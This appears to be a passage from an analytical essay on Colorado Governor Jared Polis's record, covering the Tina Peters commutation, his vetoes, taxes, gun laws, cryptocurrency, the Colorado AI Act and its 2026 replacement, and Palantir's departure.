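Polis accepted that Peters was guilty. He argued that nine years was far too long for a nonviolent first offender, and later added that she was elderly. He also thought she had received a harsher sentence because of her political views, which a court should not punish. He mainly compared her case with that of Sonya Jaquez Lewis, a former Democratic state senator whose felony convictions included attempting to influence a public official. Peters had gone to prison on the same charge, while Jaquez Lewis got probation and community service. "Justice in Colorado and America needs to be applied evenly," he wrote. In January he had said he had not discussed trading her release for anything with the Trump administration, though he wouldn't say whether he had discussed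 her case with it at all.

Democratic leaders in the legislature replied that the prosecution was not partisan, since a Republican district attorney had brought the case in a conservative county and a jury had convicted Peters. They said that her actions had threatened Colorado's elections, and that freeing her sent the wrong message while Trump was attacking voting by mail. Jena Griswold, the secretary of state, called the decision "an affront to democracy". Polis had said he would shorten Peters's sentence if she expressed regret, but on the day of her release she told Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, that voting machines had cheated Trump, as Riccardi (2026) reported in *Colorado elections clerk released from prison after governor commutes sentence*.

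Another objection concerned procedure. In June, Azra Taslimi and Hannah Seigel Proff, two members of Polis's 11-member clemency advisory board, revealed that the board had voted unanimously against Peters twice. Polis fired them, citing confidentiality. In December The Colorado Sun published an investigation of all 38 of his commutations. Raw Story's *Fired officials spill on fast-tracking of Tina Peters release in bombshell report* (2026) says the investigation found that Peters had got out faster than any other applicant in his eight years. Because her case was still on appeal, the governor's own rules required her to get a waiver from the board before applying. The two former members said the board never saw one. Taslimi also objected that a prisoner whose case is going back to the trial court for a new sentence can't normally seek clemency.

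Polis had a fairly strong case that the sentence was too long. Nine years is long for a nonviolent crime, although Jaquez Lewis, who had submitted fabricated letters to an ethics inquiry, is a poor comparison for an official who breached the security of the voting system she was responsible for. He has no good defense of the procedure. If justice should apply evenly, other prisoners with long sentences deserved the same quick route, and the courts had not finished with her case. Even if he made no bargain with Trump, the White House can reasonably conclude that pressuring a state works.

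Within a week the Colorado Democratic Party censured Polis and barred him from its events. Matt Hitt, a political scientist at Colorado State University, called it "really quite extraordinary" for a state party to do this to its own sitting governor. The ban was still in place in late October, when Frank (2026) reported in *Where's Gov. Jared Polis?* that leading Democrats had toured the state by bus without him. Polis said he had no regrets and that people would remember the decision "fondly".

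Polis's popularity had fallen before the commutation. In a Colorado Polling Institute survey in March 2026, 44% of voters viewed him favorably and 48% unfavorably, compared with 51% and 40% a year earlier. Frank gives the same numbers for an "April poll", which is almost certainly the same survey, covered by Axios in April. The drop may not have been entirely about Polis, since the state's two Democratic senators each lost at least five points over the same period.

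Democrat Phil Weiser, the state's attorney general, beat the Republican Victor Marx in November 2026 to succeed Polis. Weiser had filed 51 lawsuits against the Trump administration by January 2026. He takes office in January 2027.

### A check on his party, or a break with his voters?

Polis's defenders point to the size of the Democratic majorities. In 2026 the party held 43 of the 65 seats in the state House and 23 of the 35 in the Senate, so Republicans could block very little. Hitt thinks the typical Democratic legislator is to Polis's left. Legislators from safe districts mostly have to please Democrats, while a governor answers to the whole state, which Polis had won by 19 points. The commentator Eric Sondermann called him "the brake pedal for Democrats". Polis used the veto sparingly, rejecting 55 bills in eight years and signing 3,713. The Denver Gazette counted 149 vetoes by Bill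 Owens, the last Republican governor. Polis had also been openly independent in Congress.

Polis's critics can point out that he issued 23 of his 55 vetoes in his last two sessions, when he no longer needed Democrats' votes to stay in office. Hagedorn thinks those years showed what Polis had believed all along, now that he "doesn't have anything to lose". If so, the people who knocked on doors for him in 2018 and 2022 did not fully know his views. Union members had good reason to expect a Democratic governor to sign a labor bill that Democrats had passed twice. The legislature also needed less restraint than his defenders suggest. The Miami Herald reported that two of the four immigration bills Democrats introduced in 2026 in response to Trump's crackdown died quickly in committee.

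The defense works reasonably well for the vetoes, most of which came with specific objections that a moderate Democrat could share. It doesn't explain his praise for Kennedy or his decision to free Peters. No bill from the legislature required Polis to do either, and he overruled his own advisers to free Peters.

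## Is he a libertarian and a friend of technology?

Polis was the only Democrat in the House Liberty Caucus, and the libertarian label followed him to the governor's office.

### The label and its critics

Nick Gillespie of Reason, a libertarian magazine, wrote in 2022 that Polis "might be the most libertarian governor in America". He credited Polis with resisting his own party over mask mandates, loosening occupational licensing and supporting school choice. He also praised laws that guaranteed abortion rights and let children play unsupervised without their parents being reported for neglect.

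John Stossel, writing in the same magazine a year later, was less sure. Polis told him, "I'm for more freedom and lower taxes." Stossel liked his views on drugs and charter schools, but objected to free preschool, a higher tax on vaping products and Polis's belief that a shop open to the public can't turn away gay customers.

Jon Caldara runs the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver. In a Cato Institute podcast, *Resist the Urge to Suggest Jared Polis Is a Libertarian*, he asked journalists to stop calling Polis a libertarian and look at the evidence. Ari Armstrong listed much of that evidence in a 2023 column for Complete Colorado, which Caldara's institute publishes: fees on shopping bags and home deliveries, new controls on landlords, and gun laws. He wrote that calling Polis the most libertarian governor was like calling someone the most sober person at a Grateful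 Dead concert. But he conceded that Polis "certainly cares more about liberty than do most American politicians".

Progressive critics mostly complain instead that Polis favors business and the wealthy, citing his union vetoes and his views on income tax. Loren Furman, who heads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, praised his "very enthusiastic and supportive approach to the interests of business". But Colorado Politics also reported a complaint that Colorado had become the sixth most regulated state under Polis and the Democratic legislature.

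Polis presents himself as someone who backs whatever works. "I just try to do what's right," he told The Bulwark, a political news site, in 2022. Nearly every politician would say the same, so his decisions are a better guide to his politics.

### Taxes

At a conference of the conservative Steamboat Institute in 2021, Polis said the state income tax rate "should be zero". He has suggested taxing pollution instead. Many economists like this kind of swap because it discourages pollution rather than work. But it would only change what the state taxes, and a libertarian would also want the state to collect less. It would also be hard to do, because income tax supplies most of Colorado's general fund and revenue from a pollution tax falls as people pollute less. Armstrong's objection that Polis never offered a realistic plan for getting to zero is fair.

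While Polis was governor, voters cut the state income tax rate from 4.63% to 4.55% in 2020 through Proposition 116, and to 4.4% in 2022 through Proposition 121. Polis often counts these cuts among his achievements, but The Colorado Sun pointed out that Republicans had put both measures on the ballot and paid for them. It said Polis offered support when asked and was "hardly part of the campaign". Armstrong gives much of the credit to the Independence Institute, which publishes him, but the Sun's account also gives Polis little credit.

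Polis deserves more credit for a third cut, which he signed in 2024 as part of a deal on taxpayer refunds. It applies only in years when the state has a large enough surplus to return. The rate dropped to 4.25% for 2024 and then went back to 4.4%.

The two permanent cuts save most households a modest amount. A household with $100,000 of taxable income owes $4,400 a year at 4.4%, down from $4,630 at the old rate. The first cut accounts for $80 of the $230 saving and the second for $150. A household with $1 million saves $2,300. In January 2026 Polis said the average family of four was saving over $600 a year on income and property taxes together. A family would need about $261,000 of taxable income to save that much from the two rate cuts, so property tax probably accounts for most of his figure.

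In the same speech he asked for another income tax cut, although the state faced an $850 million shortfall that earlier tax cuts had helped create. He told reporters afterward that he wanted a rate of 4.2% or 4.3%, and that he had only ever wanted cuts that were "paid for", in this case by closing tax loopholes. Emily Sirota, the Democrat who chaired the legislature's budget committee, replied that wealthy Coloradans didn't need a tax cut when Trump "just gave them billions". Ty Winter, a Republican leader in the state House, complained that Polis had talked about cutting the tax for years without seriously trying to do it.

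That autumn, Frank reported, Polis campaigned against Amendment 87, which proposed replacing the flat 4.4% tax with six brackets ranging from 3.7% to 8.4%. Voters approved it in November. *Colorado's blue wave delivers historic income tax overhaul* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that it had 51.4% of the vote in preliminary results a few days after the election. The amendment raises taxes on households and businesses earning more than $500,000 and modestly lowers them for most other taxpayers. *Colorado voters approve Amendment 87, imposing higher income taxes on top earners* (Eason, 2026) reports that it is expected to raise $2 billion a year for health care, public schools and childcare. Voters also rejected Proposition 136, which would have capped the rate at 4.4%. The new brackets are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, a few days before Polis leaves office.

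Polis wasn't a libertarian just because he opposed the amendment, since Weiser, his Democratic successor, and former US Senator Ken Salazar opposed it too. All three worried about the effect on the economy, which is a reasonable concern when the top rate nearly doubles. But his opposition helps the progressive case against him. He had spent years calling for lower income taxes, then fought a measure that lowered them for most people because it raised them for the highest earners. Its bottom rate of 3.7% is well below the 4.2% he had asked for in January.

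His record on fees also weakens the claim that he wants smaller government. TABOR requires voter approval for taxes, but legislators can impose many fees on their own. Polis signed bills creating a 10-cent fee on shopping bags and a home delivery fee that started at 27 cents. The amounts are small, but Armstrong is right that a libertarian would object to bypassing voters this way.

### Guns

In April 2019, Polis signed Colorado's "red flag" law, which lets relatives or police ask a court to take guns from someone who poses a significant risk to themselves or others. A judge can order this for up to 14 days without hearing from the gun owner, and then for up to 364 days after a full hearing. Supporters see the law as a way to prevent suicides and shootings. Gun-rights groups object that people can lose their property before they have committed a crime or had a chance to defend themselves.

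In 2023 he signed a law that raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21, and another that made buyers wait at least three days. Armstrong called both a clear violation of the state constitution. A federal judge blocked the age limit that August, but an appeals court reversed the decision in November 2024.

The 2025 law went further, restricting the sale of many semi-automatic guns that take detachable magazines, including rifles like the AR-15. The original bill would have banned their sale almost entirely. Polis's office negotiated an exception for people who get a sheriff's approval and pass a safety course, which takes at least four hours for those with hunter training and 12 for everyone else. The law took effect in August 2026. Polis defended it as a way to reduce gun deaths while letting law-abiding people keep buying the guns they wanted.

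That defense is stronger against the charge that he banned the guns than against the charge that he isn't a libertarian, because buyers can still get them, but only with the government's permission. The exception does show Polis restraining his party, as he did over labor law. But gun owners faced considerably more regulation at the end of his governorship than at the start, which is the clearest evidence against calling him a libertarian.

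### Cryptocurrency and the vetoes

Polis made his fortune from internet companies, and in Congress he fought bills that he thought would damage the internet. As governor he continued to promote new technology. In September 2022 Colorado began accepting cryptocurrency for state taxes. Taxpayers pay through PayPal, which converts the currency and sends the state dollars, so Colorado takes no risk on the price of bitcoin. At launch the service cost $1 plus 1.83% of the payment, or $19.30 on a $1,000 tax bill. Paying this way can also trigger federal capital gains tax, a problem Polis had tried to fix for small purchases in 2017. The service did more to advertise Colorado to the cryptocurrency industry than to help taxpayers, because for most people it was a more expensive way to pay.

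His vetoes mattered more. In April 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have required social media companies to remove users who sold illegal drugs or guns or sexually exploited children on their platforms. Supporters, including parents whose children had died, thought the companies had done too little on their own. Polis argued that the bill would make private companies enforce the law in place of the police and threaten privacy and free speech. The Senate voted 29–6 to override him, but the House put off its vote until after the session had ended, so the veto stood.

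In May he vetoed a bill against software that landlords use to set rents. The software can use private data from competing landlords, which the bill's supporters considered a way to fix prices without meeting. Polis said he opposed collusion but feared the bill would also take away useful tools for finding vacancies and managing buildings. The same month he vetoed new safety rules for ride-hailing companies. In his veto letter, he called them "unworkable regulations" that might drive Uber and Lyft out of the state (Colorado governor's office, 2025).

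A libertarian would find the social media veto easiest to defend, because the bill affected what people could say and who could say it. The rent software veto is harder to defend on libertarian grounds. Libertarians generally like markets because sellers compete, and the bill's supporters were trying to stop landlords from avoiding competition.

Polis gave a more practical reason for his caution in May 2026. Colorado Newsline's *Polis tells Colorado lawmakers to go easy on tech regulations* (2026) reported that he warned future legislators against a "heavy hand". He argued that a state of Colorado's size could cut itself off from opportunity by writing its own rules, but could safely copy rules that California, Texas or New York had already adopted. This argument is mainly about Colorado's position in the market, and it would allow a good deal of regulation if larger states went first.

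### The Colorado AI Act

The main exception to his friendliness toward technology companies is the Colorado AI Act, which he signed on May 17, 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. According to the Colorado General Assembly's page on the act, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers of these systems and the businesses using them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The act applied even when the discrimination was unintentional. A business could support its claim to have taken reasonable care by running a risk management program, assessing the system's impact and reviewing it every year. It also had to tell people when AI was involved, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically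 feasible.

Polis signed the AI regulation bill "with reservations". In a letter to legislators, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of different rules in every state, and urged Congress to act instead. His administration had wanted a task force in place of the bill, according to *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), a report from The Sum & Substance, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site. Polis could have threatened a veto, as Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had done with a similar bill, which then failed. He explained that the act would not take effect until February 2026, which left time to improve it.

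The Colorado Sun (2024) found that some critics thought the AI bill was too broad and others thought it was too weak. The Colorado Technology Association said its definition of AI could cover all software. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the enforcement provisions were very weak but considered the bill as good as he could hope for.

The improvements took much longer than Polis expected. Within a month of signing the act, he publicly promised to revise it, along with Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez. An attempt to narrow it failed in May 2025. A special session in August 2025 only postponed the act's start date to June 30, 2026, and Colorado Politics reported that Polis then appointed a new working group without any legislators on it. That group's work led to Senate Bill 26-189, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).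 The Senate passed the bill 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. It replaced the earlier act, and its main duties begin on January 1, 2027.

The two laws differ in how they protect a rental applicant whom a large landlord rejects after a computer program scores her application. Under the 2024 act, the landlord would have been expected to check beforehand whether the program discriminated. Under the replacement, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes it, the landlord must tell her that it uses such a program and, within 30 days of rejecting her, explain the program's role in plain language. She can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. But the landlord no longer has to assess the risk of discrimination in advance, so she may have to discover any discrimination herself. Until 2030, the attorney general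 must give a business 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking the business to court.

Polis ended up with a lighter law that almost the whole legislature supported, after two years in which businesses didn't know what rules to prepare for. He is partly responsible for that uncertainty, because he signed an act he already thought needed rewriting.

He also wanted Washington to stop states from passing such laws. When House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in May 2025, Polis supported the idea, though his office told CPR News, in *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025), that it would prefer a shorter period. The Reason Foundation quoted his office as saying that the ban would give Congress time to create "a true 50-state solution". Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed the ban, arguing that Congress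 had failed to act and should not prevent states from protecting people. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. After Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December, Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported that Polis still favored a national framework but was hopeful about a new state bill.

His position on AI is hard to reconcile with his earlier position on marijuana. In Congress he tried to stop the federal government from interfering with state marijuana laws, but as governor he asked it to override state AI laws. Both positions favor lighter regulation, which he seems to care about more than which level of government decides.

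### Did the AI Act drive Palantir away?

Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US military and immigration authorities, announced in February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. It had been Colorado's most valuable public company. Some commentators, including a writer for Complete Colorado, blamed the AI Act.

Their best evidence comes from Palantir's annual reports. The Gazette's *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026), an editor's column, noted that in its reports for 2024 and 2025 the company had listed the act as a risk and compared it to the European Union's AI law. In the latest report, Palantir warned that complying with such rules might be "difficult, onerous, and costly".

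But companies use that part of an annual report to list almost anything that might hurt them, and Palantir gave no reason for leaving. The act had not taken effect, and Polis's working group was already rewriting it. Moving would not have helped much either, because the act applied to companies doing business in Colorado wherever they had their headquarters. The cost was probably not decisive either. The Reason Foundation cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year for a similar California proposal. Even costs many times higher would have been trivial for Palantir, which had $4.5 billion in revenue, though they could matter much more to a startup.

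Palantir may have had other reasons to leave. The Colorado Sun (2026) described local protests over its work for immigration authorities, and Florida has no personal income tax. The new headquarters was at first a co-working space, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026), so the company may have changed its address without relocating many employees. Polis, who believed that as many as 600 people worked directly or indirectly for Palantir in Colorado, said nobody had told him about the move in advance. The act may have added to the company's dissatisfaction, but there is little reason to think it was the main cause of the move.

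### Libertarian compared with whom?

Gillespie and Armstrong disagree less than their headlines suggest. Gillespie compared Polis with other governors, particularly Democrats in large states who had kept pandemic restrictions longer. Armstrong mostly judged him against libertarian principles, but thought Polis was probably as libertarian as anyone could be and still win statewide office in Colorado.

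Polis partly deserves the libertarian label when compared with other Democratic governors. He wanted lower income taxes, was wary of regulating technology and supported school choice. He also pushed cities to let people build more homes on their own land. Armstrong considers housing very important to real libertarians, and most of Polis's housing laws passed after both men had written about him.

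Polis looks less libertarian when compared with all governors. Several Republicans govern states with no income tax and far looser gun laws, though some of those states also ban most abortions. Whether Polis is more libertarian than they are depends on how much weight one gives each freedom. He falls well short of libertarian principle, because he expanded free preschool and kindergarten, restricted drilling, signed several gun laws and wanted to replace the income tax with another tax.
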